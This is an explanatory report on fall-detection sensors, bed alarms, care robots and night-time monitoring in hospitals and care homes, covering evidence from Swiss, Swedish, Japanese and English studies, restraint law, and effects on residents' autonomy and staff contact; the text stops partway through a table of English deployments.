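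The ceiling sensor in Eichenbrenner's study looks like a smoke detector and uses radar, which produces no picture. It sends out radio waves at 60 gigahertz and records how moving bodies reflect them. A neural network on the company's servers distinguishes someone leaving bed from someone turning over, and warnings appear on nurses' phones. Swedish hospitals are installing similar ceiling sensors for up to 2,400 beds. Siira, Gyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, explain that staff there can choose which movements trigger an alert, such as trying to leave the bed or standing up from a wheelchair. In an earlier Swedish pilot, the software sometimes mistook visitors and staff for the patient. In a Swiss pilot, about 30% of falls went undetected because people fell in unusual ways, such as rolling out of a low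 bed.

Video systems detect falls from ordinary images. SafelyYou, an American product for dementia units, uses a camera high in a corner of the bedroom. Its software reports a fall when any part of a resident's body other than the feet touches the floor. Staff receive a phone call and can watch the footage. The system has no cameras in bathrooms, so a resident who falls there still depends on someone hearing or finding them.

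### Why most fall alerts can be false

A detector can recognise nearly every fall and still be wrong most of the time it goes off, because residents spend so little of their time falling. Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein (2025), in *Robots in Nursing Homes*, put the average in nursing homes at 1.7 falls per resident a year. Suppose that a home has 60 residents and a detector that catches 95% of falls and raises 0.1 false alerts per resident per day:

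- Falls: 60 × 1.7 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.28 a day
- True alerts: 0.28 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27 a day
- False alerts: 60 × 0.1 = 6 a day
- Share of alerts that are real: 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 6) ≈ 4%

Staff would find a resident on the floor about once every four days, after more than 20 visits to people who had not fallen. In English care homes, the share of visits that found a fall would be nearer 3%, because residents there fall less often. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026) found 1,249 falls per 1,000 residents a year.

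Fall detectors, like risk models, have an alert threshold, which sets how closely a movement must resemble a fall to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more falls but also causes more false alerts, such as when a resident sits down heavily or bends to pick up a slipper. The table shows four threshold settings in the same home. The 95% row repeats the example, and the detection and false-alert figures in the other rows are invented.

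| Falls detected | False alerts per resident per day | Falls missed per year | False alerts per day in the home | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.005 | 41 | 0.3 | 36% |
| 80% | 0.02 | 20 | 1.2 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 1 | 18 | 1.5% |

Raising the share of falls detected from 60% to 80% finds 20 more falls a year and adds about 16 false alerts for each. Raising it from 95% to 99% finds only four more and adds over 1,000 false alerts for each.

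Kamo's field test, in a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders, shows how much the share of real alerts depends on how often residents fall. In the final phase, three residents fell 34 times in a combined 145 days of observation. The camera caught 23 of the falls (67.6%), and 41.8% of its alerts were real. It gave about 0.2 false alerts per resident per day, twice the rate in the example, but the share of real alerts was ten times as high because each resident fell about once every four days. If the same camera performed equally well in a home where residents fell 1.7 times a year, only about 1.4% of its alerts would be real. These figures are rough because they come from only three people. One of the paper's authors also worked for the company that runs the home.

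Laboratory results don't reflect this problem. Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, found 13 studies of fall technology for people with dementia, six of which had tested it only on healthy volunteers, typically students acting out falls. One wearable device scored 100% on 105 movements, but 35 of them were falls, a far higher proportion than in daily life in a care home.

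Even when few alerts are real, the false ones may not burden residents much. In the 60-resident example, each person gets one unnecessary visit every ten days or so, which may be justified if the system finds someone on the floor at 3 a.m. Bed-exit alarms go off far more often. On the Swiss hospital ward that Eichenbrenner and colleagues studied, the radar gave about ten warnings per patient per day, or some 850 for each bed-exit fall that still happened. In many of these cases, the radar had correctly detected the patient getting up, and the warning was false only as a prediction of a fall.

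Frequent alerts can also make staff slower to respond. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care* (2019), a review of research in care homes, counted how often its studies mentioned each problem with alarms. The most common problem, with 23 mentions, was that alarms do not work on their own. Staff tiring of alarms had 12 mentions. These counts reflect what researchers noticed and are weak evidence of how large each effect was.

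### Do alarms prevent falls and injuries?

Most of the strong evidence comes from hospitals, where people stay for days rather than years and more nurses are on duty. In a trial published in 2012, researchers paired 16 nursing units in an American city hospital by their past fall rates, and a computer picked one unit from each pair to receive training and technical support in using bed alarms. The trial covered 27,672 patients over 18 months and found no clear difference in falls or injuries. The ratio for falls between the groups was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.85 to 1.53. However, the units with support used alarms on only about 6% of patient-days, so even a useful alarm might have made little difference to their totals.

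Later trials support the same conclusion. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 randomised studies and found a ratio of 0.93 for falls (interval 0.83 to 1.04). On a full 30-bed ward, the best estimate amounts to about two fewer falls a year. For falls that caused injury, the ratio was 1.00 (0.87 to 1.16).

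Alarms looked effective once Haines and colleagues added 45 non-randomised studies. Studies registered in advance had less favourable results. In unregistered studies, fall rates tended to be unusually low in the last few periods of data, which suggests that some researchers stopped collecting data after a run of good results. Industry links made less difference than registration. The seven comparisons with such links did not favour alarms significantly more than the rest, although seven is too few to rule out an effect.

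The review is weaker evidence about newer systems. Only one of its 23 comparisons involving video or similar technology was randomised. Its only study from a dementia ward had favourable results but was not randomised.

In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 Melbourne wards to use fewer alarms or none. The wards changed over in pairs, each pair at the start of a randomly chosen month. Hospital representatives had agreed in advance to accept up to two more falls per 1,000 patient-days in exchange for less noise and less work. On wards that cut back, the estimated increase was 0.22, and the data just ruled out an increase above the limit. On wards told to remove all alarms, the data could not rule out an increase of up to 3.68, so the safety of doing so remains uncertain.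 Wards did not follow their instructions consistently, because staff could still use an alarm if they thought a patient needed one. Several of the researchers also worked on Haines's study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

One reason for the weak results is that staff may not arrive in time. Pu and colleagues cite observations that nurses took 65 seconds on average to reach a patient when they were not already in the room. Someone unsteady can stand up and fall well before that. Even a worker in the room may not prevent a fall. In a study of SafelyYou in California, a staff member was already in the bedroom for 44 of 253 filmed falls.

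Better sensors might still reduce falls. On the Swiss ward, Eichenbrenner and colleagues compared radar with contact mats among 119 patients who had delirium, a sudden and usually temporary state of confusion. Patients had 11.5 falls connected with leaving bed per 1,000 patient-days in the radar rooms, compared with 22.6 in the mat rooms. Researchers checked the falls against thermal recordings, which makes the count unusually reliable. However, the rates are based on about 12 and 17 falls, and room availability determined which system each patient got. The study had no group without an alarm, and mats can make people stumble, so the difference may partly reflect falls caused by the mats. The ward's team had developed the radar prototype with its manufacturer, QUMEA.

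Hospital studies of video monitoring report better results for falls than for injuries. *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026) reviewed 25 studies, in which the significant reductions in falls ranged from 25.1% to 79%. Only four of the ten studies that reported injuries found a significant reduction in them. Most of the reviewed studies compared a ward before and after monitoring began, so other improvements over the same period could account for some of the reduction. In most of the systems, a person also watched the screens and could speak to the patient, so the results are weak evidence of what software achieves alone. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (2026), a Korean study, compared monitored patients with similar unmonitored ones and found no significant reduction in falls. The monitored group had a higher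 injury rate, at 0.359 against 0.257 per 1,000 patient-days, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

There is much less evidence from care homes. Khanna and colleagues summarise a pilot in a Turkish nursing home in which 13 residents had a radar device and 13 did not. After three months, one resident with the device and two without it had fallen, which is far too few to compare the groups. Lee and colleagues cite one trial with 44% fewer injurious falls and another with 60% more, but neither result was statistically significant. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care* reports that nursing homes with AI-enhanced health records had a 9% lower rate of falls with major injury. This finding does not concern fall detectors. It is also only an association, and homes that can afford such records may differ in staffing and much else.

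### Less time on the floor

Getting help quickly matters even when a fall causes no injury, because a person who lies on a hard floor for hours can develop dehydration, hypothermia, pressure sores and muscle damage. Many residents cannot get up alone, and those with dementia may not think to press a call button. In *Fall incidents unraveled* (2013), researchers filmed 26 falls by three people in residential care, none of whom could get up unaided. They spent an average of 28 minutes on the floor when they did not use a call alarm and 11 minutes when they did.

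The main evidence that AI can shorten this wait comes from SafelyYou's own study, *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, Nickels and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include company staff. The study followed 66 residents of six California dementia units for ten months. At first the cameras recorded falls without alerting anyone. For the next four months staff received the recordings once a week, and for the last four they also got a phone call as soon as the software detected a fall.

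| Period | Average time on the floor | Median time on the floor | Median wait for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 43.2 minutes | 23.3 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| Weekly review | 22.9 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Immediate alerts | 13.6 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

In the first period, eight of the 26 residents who fell lay on the floor for more than an hour. In the last period, which had 141 falls, nobody did. This is the most valuable result, and the alerts plausibly helped. But about two-thirds of the drop in average time on the floor came before anyone received an immediate alert. Staff may have changed their rounds after watching the recordings, or paid more attention because they knew the cameras recorded how long they took. The median wait for staff was no shorter with alerts than with weekly review. The study had no comparison homes and did not measure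 whether residents became healthier.

Finding more falls can also make a home look worse. In the final phase of Kamo's study, staff recorded only 10 of the 34 falls on video. A home that added the 23 the camera caught could more than double its official fall rate, even if residents fell no more often. If inspectors give it a lower rating as a result, managers have a reason to avoid good detectors. Underreporting may affect research too, since 50 of the 61 comparisons in Haines's review relied on staff incident reports alone.

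### When an alert stops someone getting up

A bed-exit alert can increase a resident's freedom if a carer comes to help them reach the toilet, or reduce it if the carer tells them to lie down again. Lahr and colleagues conclude from this that sensors affect autonomy only indirectly, through what carers do with the information.

Malinsky and colleagues describe a project in which a robot would give the second response. Vigorous Mind, the lead author's company, plans to send a robot with an infrared camera around three American dementia units on evening and night shifts. When a resident who often falls tries to leave bed, the robot would introduce itself, ask the person to sit down and say that it is calling for help. This could make residents safer, since they may wait if they know that someone is coming. The robot would also look into the rooms of frequent fallers two or three times an hour,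 through doors that stay open. The project will measure correct detections, false alerts and whether staff think the robot makes care safer, but not whether the resident got to the toilet.

Studies of bed-exit alarms have a similar gap. Eichenbrenner and colleagues found that nurses stayed in the room after a warning for a daily median of 16.3 minutes with radar and 23.2 with mats. The shorter time does mean a lighter workload, as they conclude, but for the patient it could mean either fewer interruptions or less help and company, and the timestamps cannot show which. Men and patients with better cognition set off more warnings, probably because they moved about more independently. Staff may therefore interrupt the people most able to get up alone more than other patients.

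Patients' own reports are clearest about noise. Pu's team collected questionnaires from 1,319 patients, and those on wards that set out to eliminate alarms said that alarms disturbed their sleep less often. These patients were also less likely to have their call bell, phone and table within reach, a possible drawback of removing the alarms. *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry and colleagues, 2023) notes that in earlier studies, bed and chair alarms did not change patients' ability to function, fear of falling or quality of life. This is some evidence against the claim that alarms do serious harm, but it comes from hospital stays. Staying in bed to avoid an alarm may matter more over a few years than over a few weeks.

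Staff reactions are mixed. Lahr and colleagues surveyed 11 nurses on a Swiss old-age psychiatry ward. All were willing to use sensors and expected them to help, especially at night. Siira and colleagues report that in the Swedish pilot, staff noticed risks earlier and had less need to sit in the room and watch. In the Swiss pilot, some staff felt that the system was monitoring them too. Lahr and colleagues also warn that patients could have less contact with staff if staff visit during the day only when an alarm sounds.

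### When monitoring counts as restraint

American nursing home residents have a legal right to be free from physical restraints that staff use for discipline or convenience and that no medical symptom requires. Since 2017, federal guidance for inspectors has treated position-change alarms as possible restraints. These include bed and chair pads, bedside mats, clips on clothing and infrared beams, but not door alarms meant to stop residents wandering off. An alarm that the resident can hear may have the same effect as a restraint if the resident stays still for fear of setting it off. The guidance lists lost dignity, reduced mobility, incontinence and disturbed sleep as possible harms. It does not ban position-change alarms, and whether one counts as a restraint depends on how it affects the particular resident.

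A radar that sends a silent message to a worker's phone avoids the noise, but it may still make residents afraid to move. A resident who learns that someone appears and objects whenever they sit up may stop sitting up. The guidance concentrates on alarms that residents can hear, so it is less clear how an inspector should treat silent alerts that have this effect.

Under Dutch law, the rules for monitoring depend first on whether the resident accepts it. The Care and Coercion Act (*Wet zorg en dwang*), in force since 2020, covers people with dementia or an intellectual disability. It lists supervision, which can include cameras and sensors, separately from restricting movement and locking someone in, but all three can count as involuntary care. Monitoring is involuntary if the resident resists it, or if neither the resident nor a representative entitled to decide has agreed. Staff may then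 use it only to prevent serious harm and when no voluntary or milder option will work. They must also follow a step-by-step procedure that involves other professionals and sets time limits. If a resident cannot make the decision, restricting their movement requires this procedure even when the representative agrees and the resident does not object. A sensor that only reports falls can therefore be subject to different rules from one that staff use to keep someone in bed.

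According to Lahr and colleagues, a sensor is not in itself a measure that restricts freedom of movement under the Swiss Civil Code, but what staff do in response to it can be. The Dutch approach protects a resident who simply dislikes being watched, whereas the Swiss and American approaches depend mainly on whether the resident's movement is affected. Staff may not notice that effect if the resident has quietly given up trying to get out of bed.

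### What sensors could replace

The best argument for monitoring is that the alternative may be worse. Homes have long tried to prevent falls with bed rails and belts, kept people with dementia behind locked doors, and opened bedroom doors every hour at night to check on sleeping residents. Lahr and colleagues argue that sensors support autonomy most when they replace something more restrictive, such as physical restraint. They also point out that having a nurse watch someone constantly seriously intrudes on privacy, apart from the cost. A bed sensor could give more freedom to a resident who would otherwise spend the night behind rails.

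The argument depends on the home removing the rails. In the 2012 hospital trial, much greater use of bed alarms did not change the number of patients staff physically restrained. The Swiss delirium ward used no physical restraints, because keeping patients moving is central to their recovery, but staff badges still controlled its doors, partly to stop patients wandering. A home making this argument can test it by counting bed rails, belts, locked doors and night-time wakings before and after it installs sensors.

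Homes can also choose which alerts to switch on. The Swiss ward ran fall detection in every patient room but used the radar's bed-exit warnings in only some of them, so the two functions can work separately. A home could keep fall detection on but leave bed-exit warnings off for a resident who walks fairly well and dislikes interruptions. The resident could get up undisturbed and would still get help quickly after a fall. Staff would lose the chance to arrive before a fall, which could matter for someone who cannot stand safely and wants help. For other residents the loss is probably small, because there is little evidence that bed-exit alarms prevent falls.

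## Do care robots give Japanese staff more time with residents?

Japan has subsidised care robots since 2013, partly in the hope that they will do the heavy and repetitive work and free staff to attend to residents. Much of the evidence comes from a survey of hundreds of nursing homes by economists and from the anthropologist James Wright, who spent seven months in one home. The survey found that homes with robots had more staff, less use of restraint and fewer pressure sores. The home Wright studied tried three robots and gave up all of them.

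Most of the robots that the economists studied were of a different kind from Wright's. Japan's industry ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses, decides and acts physically, but official surveys also count monitoring devices as care robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.0% of 857 nursing homes had a robot of some kind in 2017. Monitoring devices were the most common (14.9% of homes), followed by lifting aids (7.7%), machines that help residents move, bathe or use the toilet (5.3%) and communication robots (2.8%).

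### What changed in homes that bought robots

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed Japanese homes in early 2020 and again in early 2022. The first round probably had more than 700 respondents, since an overlapping team that included Eggleston mentions a survey of that many managers in January 2020. The resulting panel data let the economists relate changes in a home's robots to changes in its staffing, as well as compare one home with another. They adjusted for size, management practices, location and the effects of Covid-19. But the robots were not randomly assigned, and a home that buys them may be improving in other ways at the same time.

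In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the economists report that having 10% more robots was associated with 0.24% more staff overall and about 0.3% more care workers. The link was strongest for monitoring devices. Homes had 7.7 of these on average in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more care workers or nurses. Staff also left less often as homes acquired more robots.

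The extra staff would add little time with each resident. Suppose the extra 1.2 people each work 20 hours a week in a home with 71 residents, the average for homes with robots in the 2017 data. Even if they spent every minute with residents, each resident would gain about 20 minutes a week. Homes with more monitoring and lifting robots also had more residents, who would need some of that time.

Most of the extra staff were non-regular workers, who are often part-time and have fewer benefits. Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* adds that robots were associated with less demand for experienced workers. Residents might therefore be cared for by more people but know fewer of them, although lower turnover would help residents get to know staff.

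Restraint use and pressure ulcers (sores from staying too long in one position) both decreased as homes adopted robots, especially monitoring devices. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in ulcers and a 7% reduction in night-time falls. Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls. The economists suggest that frail residents may struggle when they use new equipment to move about more. An inspector would count those falls against the home, but some residents may think moving about more freely is worth the risk.

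Extra staff could explain part of the improvement. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which used surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes in 2020, 2022 and 2024, found fewer ulcers in homes with more care staff per resident, but no link between staffing and restraint. So the drop in restraint probably has another cause. Staff may feel able to lower a bed rail once a sensor will warn them, or the homes that bought sensors may already have been trying to restrain people less.

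The economists' most relevant claim for residents' company is that staff put more effort into work that needs a person. They infer this from the share of tasks that robots performed in communication, mobility and transfers (moves between, say, a bed and a wheelchair). That share rose as homes bought the matching type of robot. In a university release from the Kellogg Institute, Lee describes the work that needs a person as involving "human touch, empathy and dexterity".

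Managers' estimates of the share of tasks done by robots don't measure residents' contact with staff. If a manager estimates that robots do a fifth of the transfers, staff may have used the time saved to talk with residents, but they may also have used it to keep records or work a shorter shift. The question about tasks came in the second survey, so the 2020 shares presumably depend on managers' memories. Communication was also one of the tasks that robots took over, so residents may have talked to staff less.

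### Using subsidies to isolate the effect of robots

Homes with robots differ from other homes in ways that also affect staffing. In the 2017 data they were larger, and 59% had raised wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of homes without robots. A well-run home may have robots and keep its staff without one causing the other. Homes that cannot find workers also have more reason to buy robots, which can bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

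Eggleston and colleagues tried to solve this problem with an instrument, a variable that makes a home more likely to buy a robot but has no other connection with its staffing. They used the number of robots per nursing home that each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, which ranged from zero to 1.16. Subsidies typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. If these plans were related to staffing only through robot purchases, any extra staff in the more generous prefectures would be due to the robots.

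Suppose one prefecture plans half a robot more per home than another. By the study's estimate, about 21.4 more homes in every 100 will then own a robot. If average staffing is 6% higher in the first prefecture, the estimated effect of adopting robots is a 28% increase in staffing (6 ÷ 0.214), because the method assigns the whole difference to those additional homes. The 28% is inferred from differences between prefectures, not observed by comparing homes with and without robots. The division also magnifies errors. If something else raised staffing in the first prefecture by 1%, it would add nearly five percentage points to the result.

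The table compares the instrument's results with an ordinary comparison of homes, adjusted for their characteristics.

| Outcome in homes with robots | Ordinary comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more (not significant) | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more (not significant) | 26% more |
| Regular care workers | 3% more (not significant) | 8% fewer (not significant) |
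| Non-regular care workers | 8% more (not significant) | About twice as many |
| Managers who call staff retention a problem | 1.6 percentage points fewer (not significant) | 26 percentage points fewer |

The estimates for non-regular staff are surprisingly large. The average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, so doubling would add another 12. The study treated changes in logarithms as percentage changes, which is accurate only for small changes. An exact conversion would mean that the number of workers nearly tripled.

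To serve as an instrument, the subsidies must affect robot purchases, which they clearly did. They must also be unrelated to other influences on staffing and affect staffing only through robots. Researchers can argue for these two conditions but not prove them. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and they adjusted for other grants, including money for recruiting care workers. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered robot subsidies, so the differences in 2017 partly reflected how early each prefecture began offering them.

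The way officials made the plans is a weakness in Eggleston and colleagues' method. Municipalities first asked nursing homes whether they intended to buy robots, then sent their plans to the prefecture. A prefecture with many ambitious, expanding homes could therefore have both a high target and a growing workforce. The researchers think the process supports their method, since national officials reviewed the plans and robots took only a small part of the budget. But the reviews did not remove the influence of the homes' own intentions.

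Results have also changed between versions of the study. A summary of an earlier version by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported little effect on overall staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) found more employment and lower monthly wages for regular nurses. The 2026 version again finds more employment, but estimates a non-significant decrease in care worker turnover. Such changes are common in revisions, but they make the exact percentages less convincing.

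The 2026 study did not measure resident outcomes. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* mentions possible improvements in continuity and quality of care, but Eggleston and colleagues infer these from staffing and retention. The study also counted staff rather than the hours they worked. The researchers acknowledge that a home that replaces one full-time worker with two part-time workers has more staff but may provide no more care. Before any adjustment, homes with robots had 0.72 care workers per resident and other homes had 0.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

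### Three robots on trial

Wright did fieldwork at "Sakura", a pseudonym for a publicly funded nursing home in Kanagawa, near Tokyo. The home had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. More than half used wheelchairs, and nearly all had some dementia or a serious physical disability. Wright observed care work at the home before, during and after the robot trials. The trials lasted six weeks, according to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's 2023 book about the project.

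Hug, a robot that lifted residents during transfers, seemed to meet an obvious need. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, notes that 86% of staff complained of back pain and that each resident who needed lifting needed it eight times a day. Allison puts the total at 400 lifts a day. At that rate, one extra minute per lift would add nearly seven hours of work a day.

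Staff had to fetch Hug before they could lift anyone. It was too big for some rooms and corridors, where it could block the way, and it did not suit every resident's body. Many staff also objected to the idea of lifting people by machine. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that staff wanted to care with their own hands, and that one thought Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Staff usually joked and gossiped with residents during transfers, and they had less opportunity to do this when using Hug.

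Pepper, a humanoid robot that speaks, led exercise sessions. The home's manager had hoped it would sing local songs, since karaoke and music therapy were regular activities at Sakura, but staff could not choose the songs on the trial model. Marshall concludes from the book that the robots were of little use to residents unless staff also took part. Workers are still running the exercise session if they have to set up Pepper and encourage people to follow it.

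Some workers elsewhere also found Pepper difficult to set up, according to a manager at the company that sold it. They wanted a robot that moved around on its own and obeyed spoken commands, the manager said in the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018).

Staff had less to do to operate Paro, the robot seal, but they had to watch how residents reacted to it. They also had to clean, store and move all three robots. Wright argues that the robots "displaced rather than replaced" human labour, because looking after machines took the place of some of the skilled work of communicating and building relationships with residents. The robots also raised the home's costs.

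The manager decided after the trials that none of the robots had saved enough work to be worth keeping. The home was open to other technology, though. Staff already used tablets for records, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job that staff disliked and that involved no contact with residents.

Sakura is only one home, and six weeks may be too short for staff to get used to a machine. But Wright also interviewed people at robot companies and managers and staff at several Japanese homes that had bought robots, and found that staff and residents had largely stopped using the robots within months. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* studied two exceptions, homes that had used wearable lifting aids every day for a long time, mainly for work that strains the lower back. A worker who wears the aid can still hold the resident,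 which avoids one of the objections to Hug.

*Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines* (CaMP Anthropology, 2025) gives another reason not to generalise from Sakura. Bender, an anthropologist, went to Denmark to study Paro because care services there were the first to make it part of dementia care.

### What the staff thought and what Ito wanted

Ito, a resident at Sakura who had dementia and was fond of animals, became very attached to Paro. She wanted to eat with it and take it back to her room, and she spoke to people less. Some staff thought the robot was good for her, but others worried that it was encouraging her to withdraw and making her dementia worse.

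Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, argues that the book pays too little attention to how Ito may have experienced this. Hundt, a robotics researcher who also draws on disability studies, suggests that Paro may have comforted Ito, or given her a break from a noisy, crowded place or an acceptable excuse to be alone. Some residents may have undiagnosed autism, and an intense interest and time alone can help autistic people. If so, taking Paro away and pressing a resident to socialise could reduce her autonomy to suit other people's idea of a good social life.

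This explanation is speculative. Hundt did not observe Ito and says the example of autism may not apply to any resident in the book. Time alone with Paro could have been a choice, a symptom of dementia or a result of having no better company. But the staff who worried were also guessing, much as they do when they fill in a staff-rated score. They also assumed that less conversation was a loss, which may be wrong for someone who finds conversation tiring.

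Allison's account supports part of the objection. Some residents did not mind the robots or welcomed them, especially Paro, whereas staff objected that machines interfered with the personal touch. A resident of another home, quoted by the World Economic Forum, said of Paro, "Once I touched it, I couldn't let go." These reactions don't show lasting benefit, which is a question for the trials of companion robots. Hundt does not claim that a home should necessarily buy Paro, which is expensive, adds to staff workload and raises concerns about infection.

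### How far do the findings conflict?

Differences between the machines explain much of the apparent conflict. Only 3.3% of homes in the 2017 survey had non-wearable lifting robots, such as Hug, and 2.8% had communication robots, such as Paro and Pepper. A bed sensor takes up no corridor space and staff do not have to fetch it for each resident, so it could save work in many homes while Hug created work at Sakura. The dates explain less of the conflict, because Wright's fieldwork between 2016 and 2020 overlapped with the 2017 survey.

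Selection also makes the surveys look more favourable than Wright's account. Homes that try a robot and return it can end up in the comparison group, while those that like it remain among the owners. Sakura, for example, would have counted as a home without robots if it had answered a survey after its trials. Some homes counted as owners may also have stopped using their robots, which would then have no effect on the day of staff or residents.

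The findings on staffing are partly compatible. Wright reports that robots created additional tasks and argues that they could make it easier for homes to employ migrant workers in less secure jobs. Eggleston and colleagues found growth in non-regular employment, which could mean either that robots made the job lighter and so attracted people, or that they created extra work. Homes with robots were also more likely to employ foreign workers (20.8% against 14.3%), but the instrumental-variable analysis found no sign that robots caused this. The findings on job satisfaction are harder to reconcile. Eggleston and colleagues link robots to better retention, whereas staff at Sakura felt that Hug took away part of what they valued in the job.

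The economists and Wright also see lifting differently. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston treat it as physical work that a machine can take over so that staff can concentrate on human touch. Staff at Sakura saw lifting as a form of human touch and a chance to talk. If they are right, a lifting robot could reduce residents' contact with staff as well as the strain on staff, unless staff deliberately spend the saved time with residents. Monitoring devices raise the same problem. In a government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used the devices said these reduced visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits may help some residents sleep better but leave others with less company.

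A few small studies come closer to measuring contact, and their results are favourable to lifting equipment. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a Japanese case study, measured communication time using a care worker's gaze while talking to a resident. The same team had previously found that after long-term use of transfer equipment, care workers spoke to residents more often and both smiled more. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* reports that certain uses of Resyone, a transfer device, helped even residents with severe care needs spend time in a wider area.

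These results suggest that lifting residents by machine does not have to reduce contact with them. They are weaker evidence of what usually happens, because homes that use the equipment long enough to take part in such research have probably made it fit their routines. According to the gaze study, about half of the facilities that have introduced robotic care equipment do not seem to use it effectively.

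## What have sensors and digital records changed in European care homes?

### A Swedish ward without data-driven care

Hellstrand, Kornevs and colleagues studied what care workers know about residents and what might happen to that knowledge once homes plan care from digital data (*Tensions between real-world practices and the digitalization paradigm for data-driven services*, 2024). Over four months, Hellstrand spent 86 hours on one ward of a municipal nursing home near Stockholm, including nights and weekends, and helped serve food and push wheelchairs. The study covers 12 residents and eight assistant nurses, the staff who spent the most time with residents.

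In one example from the research, a resident called Inga moved to a new ward, and two assistant nurses from her previous ward briefed their colleagues there. They ran quickly through the medical facts, such as the neck collar she had to wear day and night, and said that these were also in the records. Then they explained that she liked talking, singing and music and hated being left alone, so they usually let her sit with them in the kitchen. Another colleague had once been Inga's home care worker and could talk to her about the cat and dog she used to have. Swedish rules limit what staff may put in the medical and social records, so they mostly pass on this kind of personal knowledge by word of mouth.

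The assistant nurses' relationships with residents affected how they organised the day. They allowed extra time for a resident who disliked being hurried in the shower. While the meals were cooking, they seated together two residents who enjoyed each other's company. Signe, another resident, told Hellstrand that it is hard to feel comfortable and safe with an unfamiliar carer. The assistant nurses considered these relationships the most important part of the job and were frustrated at having too little time for them.

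The researchers sorted the field notes into two themes, relationships as a source of knowledge and relationships as part of quality of life, and compared them with Swedish government and industry documents on data-driven care. The documents focus on measurable health data and largely equate good care with detecting disease early and treating it precisely. From this contrast, the researchers proposed that what staff learn through relationships may lose influence over daily care, and that homes may sacrifice quality of life to improve medical care.

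Both propositions describe risks that the study did not measure. The ward had no data-driven system, and Swedish homes at the time used cameras and sensors mainly to alert staff to incidents. The researchers looked specifically for moments when relationships mattered. They included only residents who seemed to remember what the study was about, which left out some who may depend even more on staff knowing their habits. But unwritten knowledge can be lost when a worker leaves.

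An English project shows how a digital system could help or hinder staff in sharing this kind of knowledge. NHS England describes care homes that linked night-time sensors to a digital record of residents' medical history and how much they joined in meals, socialising and activities, so digital records can include social life. The system also suggests why a resident may be restless and what staff should do, which NHS England presents as a way to rely less on handovers between shifts. But Inga's new carers learned from a handover that she needed company.

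### Fewer night checks in England

In English homes, acoustic sensors that detect unusual sounds or movement and alert staff replace some routine night-time visits to bedrooms. According to *Care home residents get lullabies, better sleep and fall down less*, Drovers House began a trial in April 2016 and later stopped its hourly checks. It needed consent from residents and families before switching on the sensors. One supplier's system now covers more than 6,000 bedrooms in England, according to techUK's *Ally Cares intelligent care after dark case study*.

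The table shows results from five English deployments. The first comes from NHS England, and the others from NHS Surrey and Sussex's *Falls prevention and detection technology cuts hospital admissions in half*, BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026), Care England's *Modernising Night-Time Care* and Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*. The first four used acoustic monitoring. The fifth used Nobi ceiling lamps, which detect a fall, ask the resident whether they are all right and, if necessary, send staff an alert with an image. Each result is the change from before installation to after.

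| Deployment | Size | Falls | Night checks and sleep | Staff time | Vendor's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Elderly, 2019–20 | 3 homes, 90 beds | Night falls down 55% | "Unnecessary" checks down 75% | Saving worth about £13,000 per worker a year | Ally Cares was a partner |
| Surrey, from 2023 | 4 providers | Down 57% | Disturbances down 30% | Over five hours saved a night | Ally Cares supplied the system |
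| Dorset, published 2026 | 6 homes | Down 49.2% | Two-thirds of homes cut checks; half reported better sleep | No figure | Ally Cares supplied the system |
| Quantum Care | 6 homes | No separate figure | Room entries down 90% | Checks had taken over 8,000 hours in three months | Adaptive Care co-produced the report |
| Lancashire and South Cumbria | 79 homes, about 800 lamps | Down 32% | No figure | Average response to a fall cut from 11 to 3 minutes | Nobi supplied data |

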